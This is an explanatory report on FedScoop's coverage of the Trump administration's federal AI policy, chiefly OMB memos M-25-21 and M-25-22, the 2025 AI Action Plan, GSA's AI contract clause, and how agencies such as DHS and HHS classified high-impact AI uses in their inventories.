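# FedScoop's coverage of the Trump administration's federal AI policy and memos M-25-21 and M-25-22

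## FedScoop and the April 2025 memo on how agencies use AI

FedScoop is a trade news site that covers technology in the US federal government. Since April 2025, its reporters have reported on two memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to federal agencies. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Both replaced memos from the Biden administration, and much of FedScoop's coverage is about how much the new rules differ from the old ones.

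Scoop News Group publishes FedScoop and five sister sites, including DefenseScoop and StateScoop, and markets them to advertisers as a way to meet customers. On its contact page, FedScoop claims more than 7.1 million "monthly unique engagements". Talking Biz News' job notice *FedScoop seeks a tech and government reporter* puts the daily newsletter's subscribers at more than 100,000 and lists moderating panels among the reporter's duties. The company sells advertising and runs events for officials and the technology industry, so some of the people its reporters write about are also its readers or customers. This is ordinary for the trade press, but it is a reason to read the stories alongside the government's own documents.

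Madison Alder, who came to FedScoop from Bloomberg Law and tracks government uses of AI, wrote its story on the release of the memos. She was still covering the subject in August 2026, when she reported new guidance from the government's personnel agency in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Her colleagues also cover federal AI policy. Lindsey Wilkinson wrote about the Department of Homeland Security's revised directive in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026), and managing editor Matt Bracken wrote about a watchdog report on the Small Business Administration in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

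### The rules before April 2025

In 2020, Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set principles for trustworthy AI and began the use case inventory, a list of its AI uses that each agency must publish every year. Congress later wrote the inventories into law. Biden issued a much broader executive order in 2023. Under that order, OMB director Shalanda Young's memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, set binding safeguards for agencies' riskier uses of AI. A companion memo on buying AI, M-24-18, followed the same year. Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office in January 2025, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) pointed out that the revocation did not affect what agencies had already done under it. On 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which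 directed OMB to revise M-24-10 to fit a policy of American "global AI dominance", as quoted in Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). The two new memos are dated 3 April 2025, though OMB seems to have released them on 7 April, the date given in PYMNTS's *White House Gives Federal Agencies Greater Flexibility in Adopting AI*.

### What Alder reported

Alder's main finding, stated in the subheading of FedScoop's *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government*, was that "much appears similar." She found that OMB had kept the chief AI officers, who are responsible for AI adoption and governance in each agency, and the council on which they meet. OMB also kept the annual inventories, a special process for potentially risky uses that includes testing and impact assessments, and the rule that agencies must end uses that do not comply.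 It still allowed waivers, which excuse a particular use from one or more safeguards, and kept a non-exhaustive list of uses that it presumes to be risky.

The law required OMB to keep some of this. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memo of this kind, and the Advancing American AI Act requires the inventories. OMB's decision to keep the chief AI officers is a better sign of what the new administration wanted, because Trump had revoked the Biden order that required agencies to appoint them.

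Among the changes, Alder reported that a single category, "high-impact" AI, had replaced two Biden-era ones, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. She also reported a new deadline. Young had told agencies to apply the safeguards by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI, with extensions of up to a year for those that asked OMB in time. That date had passed when Trump took office. The new memo gave agencies 365 days to document the same kind of compliance, which moved the deadline to 3 April 2026, sixteen months after the first one and four months after the longest possible extension would have run out. (Brookings gave 15 April 2026, because it misdated the memo to 15 April.)

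The third change Alder reported was to the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Critical infrastructure, medical devices and biometric identification were still on it, but election integrity and the use of AI to copy a person's voice or likeness without consent were not. A comparison with Young's list shows that the new one also no longer names the detection of emotions or deception, the monitoring and disciplining of students, recommendations on child custody and adoption, workplace surveillance, or the control of industrial emissions. An agency that uses AI for one of these purposes may still have to treat it as high-impact if it meets the definition, since the list only creates a presumption. But the agency no longer has to explain itself in writing if it concludes that the use is not high-impact.

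Under both memos, an agency's own chief AI officer grants waivers and tells OMB afterwards. Alder's story could mislead readers on this point, because it refers to the ability "to apply for a waiver", which suggests that someone outside the agency grants it.

### How an agency classifies a use under M-25-21

M-25-21, which OMB director Russell Vought signed in 2025 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, puts adoption before safeguards. The larger agencies had 180 days to publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI. All agencies had 60 days to name or retain a chief AI officer and 270 days to revise their internal policies on data, privacy and cybersecurity. Agencies must share custom-built AI code with one another, with exceptions for security and intellectual property. OMB's stated policy is to use American AI products as much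 as possible. The memo does not cover national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from its safeguards.

The safeguards apply only to high-impact AI. Vought defined this as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for agency decisions or actions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on any of the following: civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs; access to critical government services; human health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; and strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information.

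To classify a use of AI, an agency starts with the list of fifteen categories of purpose that OMB presumes to be high-impact. They include diagnosing medical conditions, identifying criminal suspects, assessing immigration risks, federal hiring and detecting fraud against government services. A benefits agency's software for flagging suspicious claims, for example, would fall under fraud detection.

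The agency then has to decide whether the software's output is a principal basis for what it does to the claimant. If the agency stops payment whenever a flag appears, the output clearly is. If an investigator weighs the flag against bank records and an interview, the agency can argue that it isn't. Vought gave no threshold for "principal". He confirmed in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision process in one of the listed categories and still fall outside the definition, because the decision does not really rest on its output. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so having a person sign off on each case does not settle the question. This left agencies a lot of discretion, and FedScoop's later stories repeatedly covered how they used it.

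An official who decides that a listed use is not high-impact must notify the chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can reverse the decision at any time and must show it to OMB on request. The agency must publish a summary of each decision and its justification, as far as law and government policy allow.

The memo words the presumption in two ways. In the section on procedure, Vought wrote that OMB automatically presumes the listed categories to be high-impact, so the agency needs a written determination to overcome the presumption. In the introduction to the list, he applied the presumption only to AI that already "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. Under that wording, the benefits agency could conclude that its flags are not a principal basis, decide that the presumption never arose, and write nothing down. The first reading fits the memo as a whole better, but the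 second is not absurd, and an agency that took it would leave no public trace of the decision.

If the use is high-impact, the agency must carry out seven minimum risk management practices:

1. It tests the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world results. Where it has no access to the model or its data, it can query the system and study the outputs.
2. It completes an impact assessment covering the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and costs. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.
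3. It monitors the AI after deployment for poor performance and adverse effects.
4. It trains the people who operate the system to interpret its output.
5. It provides suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe.
6. It gives people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
7. It offers users and the public a way to give feedback, again where appropriate.

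Pilot projects are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. People who encounter a pilot should be able to opt in or out "when possible", and the agency should still apply the minimum practices where practicable. Vought did not say how large or how long a pilot may be.

A waiver is harder to get, at least on paper. The chief AI officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of the particular system and its context, that meeting a requirement would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must recertify each waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary. A high-impact use that meets neither the minimum practices nor the terms of a pilot or waiver must stop.

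### What changed from M-24-10

Young had used the principal-basis test in both of her definitions before the Trump administration adopted it. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity that had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. AI was safety-impacting if its output directly produced an action or served as a principal basis for a decision, and the result had the *potential* to significantly affect human life or well-being, the climate or environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets.

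Vought's single definition mostly merges Young's two, but it omits the climate and environment, and Young's explicit references to voting and election infrastructure. It also drops the word "potential", which had brought in systems that might do serious harm without doing so routinely, although the body of the memo uses looser language, describing high-impact AI as AI that "could have significant impacts when deployed". Young's rights definition covered only decisions about a specific individual or entity. Vought removed that limit, so a decision about a whole neighbourhood or class of applicants arguably fits the new definition more easily.

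The procedure changed more than the definition did.

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Test for presuming that a listed use qualifies | AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | AI output is a principal basis for the decision or action |
| Who can decide that a listed use does not qualify | The chief AI officer alone, after a documented risk assessment | "An appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
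| When OMB learns of that decision | Within 30 days | On request, according to the main text |
| Minimum practices | Nine for all covered uses, six more for rights-impacting ones | Seven |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt on conditions |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

The third row is probably the most important, and neither Alder nor Brookings mentioned it. Young's memo required one senior official in each agency to assess the risk personally before a listed use could avoid the safeguards. Vought's memo lets the decision start with someone much closer to the project, and it encourages agencies to give responsibility for accepting risk to officials who answer for the project's results. These officials know the system best, but they also have the most to lose if the safeguards delay it. The new memo is also slightly inconsistent about reporting. Its closing table of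 deadlines has agencies report determinations to OMB every year, while the main text requires this only when OMB asks.

Vought cut fewer practices than the drop in their number suggests, because he folded several of Young's into others. Independent review, for example, became part of the impact assessment. He also required appeals for all high-impact AI, whereas Young had required them only for rights-impacting AI. But he dropped Young's requirements that agencies tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them and let them opt out in favour of a human where practicable. He also replaced Young's requirement to test whether a system performed worse for some demographic groups with a general duty to consider and monitor for unlawful discrimination. The loss of notice weakens the right of appeal, because claimants who do not know that software flagged their claims have little reason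 to challenge the flag.

### Continuity, a break, and a doubt

In May 2025 Brookings traced the new memos back through Biden's rules to Trump's 2020 order, and argued that OMB had chosen "not to dismantle that architecture but instead to reinforce it". In this view, agencies' earlier investments in AI staff and oversight would keep their value. By contrast, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced a "forward-leaning" mindset in place of the previous administration's "risk-averse approach", and recast chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". In the White House announcement, Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, blamed a widening gap in AI adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

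Brookings was right about the structure, because an official who knew M-24-10 would recognise nearly every part of M-25-21. But "reinforce" is too strong for a memo with fewer practices, a shorter list and weaker control over exemptions from that list. Part of the Brookings case also rests on the mistaken claim that publishing waivers was a new requirement. Young had already required agencies to publish a summary of each one. The White House overstated the break, since it promised "heightened due diligence" for high-impact uses in its own fact sheet. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) later gave a description that fits the texts better than either, finding elements similar to the Biden guidance in a "more flexible, agency-driven model".

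Quinn Anex-Ries, a senior policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, worried about whether agencies would follow the guidance. In a statement to FedScoop, he accepted that it kept the core requirements "on paper" but said it "remains to be seen how faithfully this guidance will be implemented." He was particularly concerned that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting group, which reportedly planned to use AI, might not follow the framework. M-25-21 does not mention DOGE, and OMB did not immediately reply when Alder asked how the memos would apply to it.

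Earlier experience gave reason for the doubt. Three months before the memos appeared, Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2025) noted that assessments of earlier federal AI directives, including the 2020 order, had found "weak and inconsistent implementation". When the new deadline arrived, FedScoop's reporters asked 28 agencies about their implementation for a story headlined *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

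## Faster buying and wider use of AI after the July 2025 Action Plan

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors had worked on 72% of the fully deployed AI uses for which agencies disclosed the developer. An agency can test and monitor a contractor's system only as far as the contract allows, so the safeguards in M-25-21 depend partly on M-25-22, its companion memo on buying AI.

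### Buying AI under M-25-22

*Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), the Biden-era memo M-24-18, called for collaboration within and between agencies, management of risk and performance, and a competitive market. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) kept all three themes, but put competition first and added the word "American" to it. It also kept the earlier memo's scope almost word for word, including the exemption for common commercial products, such as word processors, in which AI is a minor feature.

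Under M-25-22, an agency first assembles a team with expertise in areas such as purchasing, cybersecurity, privacy and civil rights. The team lists the system's foreseeable uses and makes an initial judgement about whether any is likely to be high-impact. The agency discloses this to vendors when practicable, and tests competing products as far as it can before choosing one. The contract must let the agency keep evaluating the system after the purchase, using test data the vendor cannot see. It must also bar the vendor from training commercial AI on non-public agency data without explicit consent, and guard against lock-in, where switching to another vendor becomes too expensive.

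The preference for American AI, which M-25-22 shares with M-25-21, was new. Vought set no quota and did not define how much of a model's development must happen in the United States. He also gave the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide contracts, 200 days to build an online repository where agencies could share contract clauses, negotiated prices and other tools. The deadline was new, though FedScoop's *White House issues guidance for purchasing AI tools to US agencies* had listed sharing among the main aims of the 2024 memo. Only executive branch agencies can use the repository, so outsiders cannot check what is in it.

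Vought exempted existing contracts until renewal, whereas Young had told agencies to identify their contracts for riskier AI by 1 November 2024 and make them compliant a month later. He also dropped the requirement that chief AI officers send OMB a progress report, and replaced Young's extra practices for buying generative AI and biometrics with a promise of "playbooks" on both.

In a footnote to M-25-22, Vought repeated the definition of high-impact AI from M-25-21 but changed "a principal basis" for a decision to "the primary basis". A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, so a contracting officer who works from M-25-22 alone might apply the safeguards to fewer systems.

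Counting from 3 April 2025, M-25-22's start date is 30 September 2025, and the memo covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after that day. The law firm Wiley's summary, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025), gives 1 October and applies the memo to all contracts awarded after that date. This is slightly too broad, because contracts that agencies put out to tender earlier are exempt until renewal. Agencies had until 29 December to update their purchasing procedures. GSA's 200-day deadline fell on 20 October, during a 43-day government shutdown. In December, Vought wrote that GSA's sample contract terms would appear in a shared repository "when available", which suggests that at least part of the work was late.

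### What the Action Plan asked of agencies

On 23 July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which contains more than 90 recommended actions. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is an archived copy of the text. In the part on government, the White House credited OMB with "reducing onerous rules imposed by the Biden Administration" and recommended several further steps:

- The government should make the Chief AI Officer Council the main venue for agencies to coordinate on AI adoption.
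- Agencies should be able to lend each other specialists, such as data scientists and software engineers, at short notice.
- GSA should run a "procurement toolbox" from which any agency could easily choose among several models and adapt them, and should help agencies pass AI tools to one another.
- Agencies should give every employee whose work could benefit from frontier language models access to them and training, "to the maximum extent practicable".
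- OMB should bring together a group of agencies that serve the public to pilot AI in those services.

The first of these added little, because Vought had already given the council that role in M-25-21. The fourth is the most ambitious, but it is hard to combine with safeguards that agencies apply one use at a time, because an employee with a general-purpose chatbot can start using it to help decide a benefits claim before anyone has considered whether that use is high-impact.

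Alder's FedScoop article on the plan, *Trump AI plan and orders aim to deregulate, police bias and compete globally* (2025), is mostly about deregulation and ideological bias. It discusses agencies' own use of AI near the end, in a passage that also describes continuity with Biden's policies. Jason Oxman, head of a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, praised the plan. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it a "missed opportunity" for failing to ensure responsible development, though he welcomed its support for open-source models and for better ways of evaluating AI.

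In August 2025, GSA launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try out major AI models. GovCIO's *One Year Later* describes it as free to agencies. GSA also signed "OneGov" deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, under which the companies offered their models to agencies for $1 or less for a year. The military got its own platform, GenAI.mil, in December, and the Pentagon counted more than 1.5 million users by June 2026.

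In summer 2026, FedScoop reported that millions of federal employees had been using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under OneGov deals that would expire the following month. Low introductory prices got these tools to staff quickly, but they also led agencies to rely on products before knowing the long-term price, which the lock-in rules in M-25-22 are meant to prevent.

### The demand for "unbiased" AI

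The Action Plan also recommended that the government buy frontier language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The same day, Trump signed an executive order on this titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. A senior official told reporters that diversity, equity and inclusion was the "main" target, and that the White House expected GSA to write contract language requiring truthfulness. Jain objected that the government should not act as "a Ministry of AI Truth".

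OMB issued its instructions on 11 December 2025 in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which set out the order's two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a large language model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into the model's outputs, unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them.

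M-26-04 mostly requires agencies to get documents from vendors. An agency buying a language model must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report biased outputs, and a summary of the model's training, risks or test results. It may ask for more, including the vendor's own bias tests, the model's standing instructions, and any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulations. It should make the relevant terms a condition of payment, so it can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

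In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The text supports both criticisms, since Vought set no score that a model must reach, and agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", at the latest before they extend them. Developers already publish most of the documents on the basic list, so complying probably takes them little work, but agencies learn little from these documents about whether a model is neutral.

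GSA's proposed contract clause went further. FedScoop dates the first draft to January 2026, but Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) date it to 6 March in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Their date is more convincing because they link it to a specific update of GSA's contracts. That draft applied to any contract "for AI capabilities", a term GSA did not define, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. After industry complaints, GSA published a narrower version on 17 June that covers only contracts where a language model processes government data.

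Under the revised terms, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, contractors could not train models on government data. They would have to give 30 days' notice before replacing a model and seven days' notice of any change that materially increased bias or weakened safety guardrails. The government could test models for neutrality against secret benchmarks, and a contractor whose model failed might have to pay for its removal, up to a percentage of the contract's value. GSA had thus added tests and penalties to OMB's policy, which relied largely on disclosure.

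FedScoop covered GSA's 14 July 2026 listening session on this draft in *Despite revisions, GSA's proposed AI acquisition rule still falls short, stakeholders say* (2026). Menaka Kalaskar, a lawyer at the data company Palantir, called the notice periods "unworkable" for companies that sell software as an online service. She warned that if the main developers rejected the terms, agencies would have to buy those developers' most advanced AI through other agencies' contracts. Palantir has an obvious interest in looser terms, but the warning is plausible because the clause would apply only to purchases through GSA.

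Other speakers argued that neutrality is subjective and that GSA had not defined it. Alston & Bird recorded complaints about the lack of objective benchmarks and standard metrics, and proposals to tie the requirement to existing technical standards. Without such benchmarks and metrics, a contractor cannot know in advance whether its model will pass, which is a serious problem because the clause carries financial penalties.

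Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thought the data protections might be too weak. She supported the ban on training, but said a vendor can also learn from how an agency uses its product, including what the agency struggles with and what it might need next. GSA had tried to cover this, but she wanted clearer boundaries so that officials could enforce them.

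Shane Shaneman of Nvidia asked GSA to put the duties on whoever operates or integrates a model, so that agencies could still use open models. A contractor that downloads a free model usually has no contract with its publisher, so it cannot pass on the government's terms. This objection is strong because the administration's own Action Plan encourages open models and M-26-04 exempts those that agencies acquire under free open-source licences.

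*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were still objecting to the clause in August. GSA still issued it after incorporating some of the comments, using its own authority to make a "deviation" from the usual regulations ahead of formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) says the clause took effect on 19 October. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) found that some of the earlier critics were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it would work in practice.

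### What agencies reported in autumn 2025

Agencies' compliance plans under M-25-21, and the larger agencies' AI strategies, were due by 30 September 2025. In *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*, FedScoop reported finding about 20 plans and 14 strategies across 22 agencies, but neither document for nine of the roughly two dozen major agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers (CFO) Act. NASA and the Justice Department mentioned the government shutdown when FedScoop asked, although it began after the deadline.

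The agencies that published plans mostly named the same barriers as a year earlier: poor access to good data, inadequate computing infrastructure, a shortage of people with AI skills, and limited resources. The Department of Energy described its data and infrastructure problems in almost the same words as in 2024. The Department of Transportation, which had identified no barriers the year before, blamed "structural impediments to execution" and said it did not lack innovative ideas. Two small agencies reported no specific barriers.

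These answers only partly support the White House's view that bureaucracy and outdated procurement were largely to blame for slow adoption. The Energy Department complained that staff could not get the latest tools because the services were waiting for FedRAMP authorisation, the government's security approval for cloud services. But faster purchasing does not fix an agency's data or teach its staff to use AI, and the administration's other policies may have made the lack of skills worse. Brookings counted 318 federal job listings that specified AI skills in 2024, but only 160 for full-time roles requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025. It also noted that many recently hired AI specialists were still on probation when the administration cut the workforce, which made them easier to dismiss.

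Agencies also differed widely in how they handled high-impact AI. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Export-Import Bank and the Federal Housing Finance Agency said they had none. Energy had set up a working group, which wrote a checklist for classifying uses, and Labor had introduced a form for recording how each use met the safeguards. Transportation had a mandatory database of determinations, waivers and plans for reducing risk, and a review committee to advise its chief AI officer. Most of the agencies' plans described a process for granting waivers, but no agency said it had granted one.

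### How much adoption grew

Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, argued for faster buying at an April 2026 conference that FedScoop produced. He said acquisition and security reviews often take so long that agencies end up with outdated technology, and he was relieved that they could now get new products as companies release them. He said AI would free employees for questions that need human judgement, and suggested using it to check that policy documents match the president's intentions. The Administration for Children and Families already had tools to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders on diversity.

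OMB's consolidated inventory for 2025, published the same month, lists 3,611 uses of AI, which seems to support the claim of faster adoption. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported a rise of nearly 70%, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reported 105%. Both calculations are correct, but they use different totals for 2024. Government Executive used 1,757, which appears to be OMB's first count, before late submissions raised the total to 2,133. The higher total makes for a fairer comparison and also fits the Brookings analysis, in which 351 uses made up 16.5% of the 2024 inventory, implying a total of about 2,130.

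| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2024 count | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Fuller 2024 count | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Fuller count, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |

NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the increase over the fuller count. Its reported uses of AI rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither its strategy nor its actual use of AI had changed much. The agency had begun to include research and development projects that it previously left out. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings said the government-wide rise probably came from both better reporting and new uses, as well as from NASA.

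Even the remaining 51% rise is in the number of entries, which is a poor measure of how much agencies use AI. About 9% of the entries are retired projects, and Brookings found that nearly 60% of projects with a reported stage were pilots or had not reached deployment. Growth was also uneven, as large agencies' share of all entries rose from 69% to 76%, while the 11 small agencies that reported had only 60 uses between them. The inventory leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and, according to Brookings, AI that DOGE deployed.

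Ueland's figure is better evidence of wider use. He said more than three quarters of CFO Act agencies had reported deploying at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. Some CFO Act agencies, such as the National Science Foundation, have far fewer employees than that, so nearly every agency large enough to qualify must have done so. Such a chatbot may be a single line in an agency's inventory, or appear only in the separate list of commercial products that some agencies published for the first time. But Ueland counted employees with access to a chatbot, and he gave no figure for how many used one or what they used it for.

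## How agencies decided which uses are high-impact

According to FedScoop, agencies labelled 12% of the uses in the 2025 inventory high-impact. A year earlier, they had labelled roughly 16% rights-impacting or safety-impacting. FedScoop also found 110 uses in a new category for AI that an agency presumed to be high-impact but then determined was not. Agencies can run these uses without the minimum risk management practices.

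### Why the share fell

The share of uses labelled high-impact fell even though their number rose from 351 to 445, because the rest of the inventory grew faster. Much of this was due to NASA, which labelled only one of its 425 uses high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share is about 14%. The lower percentage therefore does not by itself show that safeguards weakened. The 2024 share is also uncertain. The CIO Council's *AI in Action*, an official summary of that year's inventory, put it at about 13%, probably because it used OMB's smaller first count.

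Brookings matched more than 1,000 individual uses from one year to the next by agency and name. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Another eight uses gained one. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. So agencies mostly carried over their old labels, but the matches cover only 207 of the 351 uses flagged in 2024. Agencies may have retired, renamed or reclassified the other 144.

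The label also affects what the public can find out. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to report details of testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals only for deployed uses they consider high-impact. It has instructions for publishing waivers but none for publishing decisions that a listed use is not high-impact, and it lists no inventory field for the agency's reasons. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published short reasons anyway.

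Veterans Affairs labelled 59% of its AI uses high-impact, compared with 36% at Justice, 23% at DHS and less than 1% at HHS. Government Executive counted 215 high-impact uses at Veterans Affairs, or 48% of the government's total, slightly less than the "majority" FedScoop reported. Different missions explain some of the variation between agencies, since Veterans Affairs treats patients and NASA mostly does research. But agencies also seem to have interpreted the test differently. Veterans Affairs gave the label to software that summarises clinical data and to a call-centre voicebot. DHS and HHS did not give it to software that pulls information from records about immigrants and children, partly on the ground that the software only extracts data.

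### Homeland Security and ELITE

FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active uses in the January 2026 DHS inventory that the department considered high-impact, 108 that it did not, and 46 that it had presumed to be high-impact but determined were not. Many of the 46 belonged to Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

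DHS did not exempt all law enforcement uses. Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 35 law enforcement uses with the high-impact label. The uses DHS labelled include Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people by face or fingerprint. The exemption that drew the most attention was for Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), a Palantir tool that ICE has used since June 2025. DHS published its full reasoning for this exemption, which makes it a useful test case.

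An official classifying ELITE, a tool for finding people ICE may want to arrest, would start with OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. For law enforcement, the list includes identifying criminal suspects and "physical location-monitoring or tracking of individuals". ELITE plausibly fits, and DHS accepted that it had to overcome the presumption.

The official would then identify what the AI produces. In its inventory entry *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, DHS described a language model that extracts addresses from documents such as rap sheets and warrants, where they can be hard to read. The tool adds the addresses to leads. Officers review the leads, decide which ones they can act on and share those across offices to coordinate operations.

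The remaining question is whether the addresses are a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights. DHS said they are not, because the outputs are "limited to normalized address data", officers validate them before acting, and enforcement decisions rest on the full investigation. It concluded by denying that the AI was "a primary basis" for enforcement, which is arguably a higher bar than M-25-21's "a principal basis".

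Human validation doesn't settle whether a use is high-impact, because a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The point about narrow outputs is also weaker than it seems, because even a single address can determine where officers go to make an arrest. If officers check every address against the original warrant, they are acting on the warrant and the software has only saved them some reading. If they use the extracted address without checking it, an error could take them to the wrong home.

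Reporting on the tool also suggests that it does more than correct addresses. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, based on internal ICE material, procurement records and an official's sworn testimony, described a map of potential deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. ICE was using the tool to look for places where many people it might detain could be based. Fortune (2026) reported that the data included Medicaid records, and got no reply from DHS or Palantir about how ICE used the tool. The ACLU quoted a line from the user guide about "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets through advanced analytics". Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reported that agents testified in a court case that they had used an app called Elite during operations in Oregon.

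DHS may have applied the test correctly. It classified the output of the language model, and the map, dossiers and scores might come from conventional software that follows fixed rules, which M-25-21 does not cover. The inventory entry doesn't show whether AI also calculates the scores or ranks the targets. If it does, DHS left out the outputs most likely to influence whom ICE arrests. Varoon Mathur, a former senior AI adviser at OMB, told FedScoop that the department's classifications and the lack of identified safeguards were "jarring to see". DHS did not respond before FedScoop published.

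DHS did not apply the presumption to another Palantir product at ICE, *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, which summarises tips from the public and helps staff find urgent ones. It classed the software as not high-impact. A tool that an agency places outside the list can therefore attract less scrutiny than ELITE did.

### Health and Human Services

FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reported that HHS had labeled two of its nearly 450 uses high-impact. One will verify the identity of adults who apply to sponsor unaccompanied children. The other, at the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, checks identities for a system that supports eligibility workers. HHS listed 13 more as presumed high-impact but determined not to be.

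HHS flagged four uses in 2024, and the 2025 inventory lists none of them as high-impact. Two concerned children in the care of its Office of Refugee Resettlement. One of these two is a Palantir system that organises information about children whom the authorities have separated from their parents. A legal settlement requires CBP to send the office certain details about the parent and the reason for the separation. CBP sends them as free text, sometimes with required details missing, and the office used to track them by hand. The software extracts the details and checks whether they are complete, so staff can ask CBP for anything missing.

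HHS called this system safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025 the department wrote that the system was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices" and that its outputs were not a principal basis for a decision. The argument is plausible, because flagging a missing detail prompts staff to look for it. The tool may well help children by replacing an unreliable manual process, but nobody may notice an error, such as a record the software wrongly marks as complete. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the margin of error for such work was "extremely low".

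The other system dealt with "notices of concern", which are reports about the safety of children who have left the office's care. The office received hundreds a day and did not have enough staff to review them. In 2024, HHS said its AI would recommend which notices to prioritise. A very similar entry in 2025 has a different title and no mention of prioritising, and HHS determined that this use was not high-impact because it only extracts data and checks that forms are complete. HHS had good reason to drop the label if it had dropped the recommendations, but not if it had only shortened the description, since the AI could then still delay an urgent review and leave a child in danger. FedScoop could not confirm that the two entries were for the same system.

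The remaining two, neither yet deployed, would help the Health Resources and Services Administration review applications to its scholarship and workforce programmes. One would use generative AI to give applicants' essays a first score. HHS did not list either as presumed high-impact, so it published no reason for its decision. That decision is harder to defend than the ones about extracting data, because a score ranks applicants against each other and M-25-21's definition of high-impact covers access to education.

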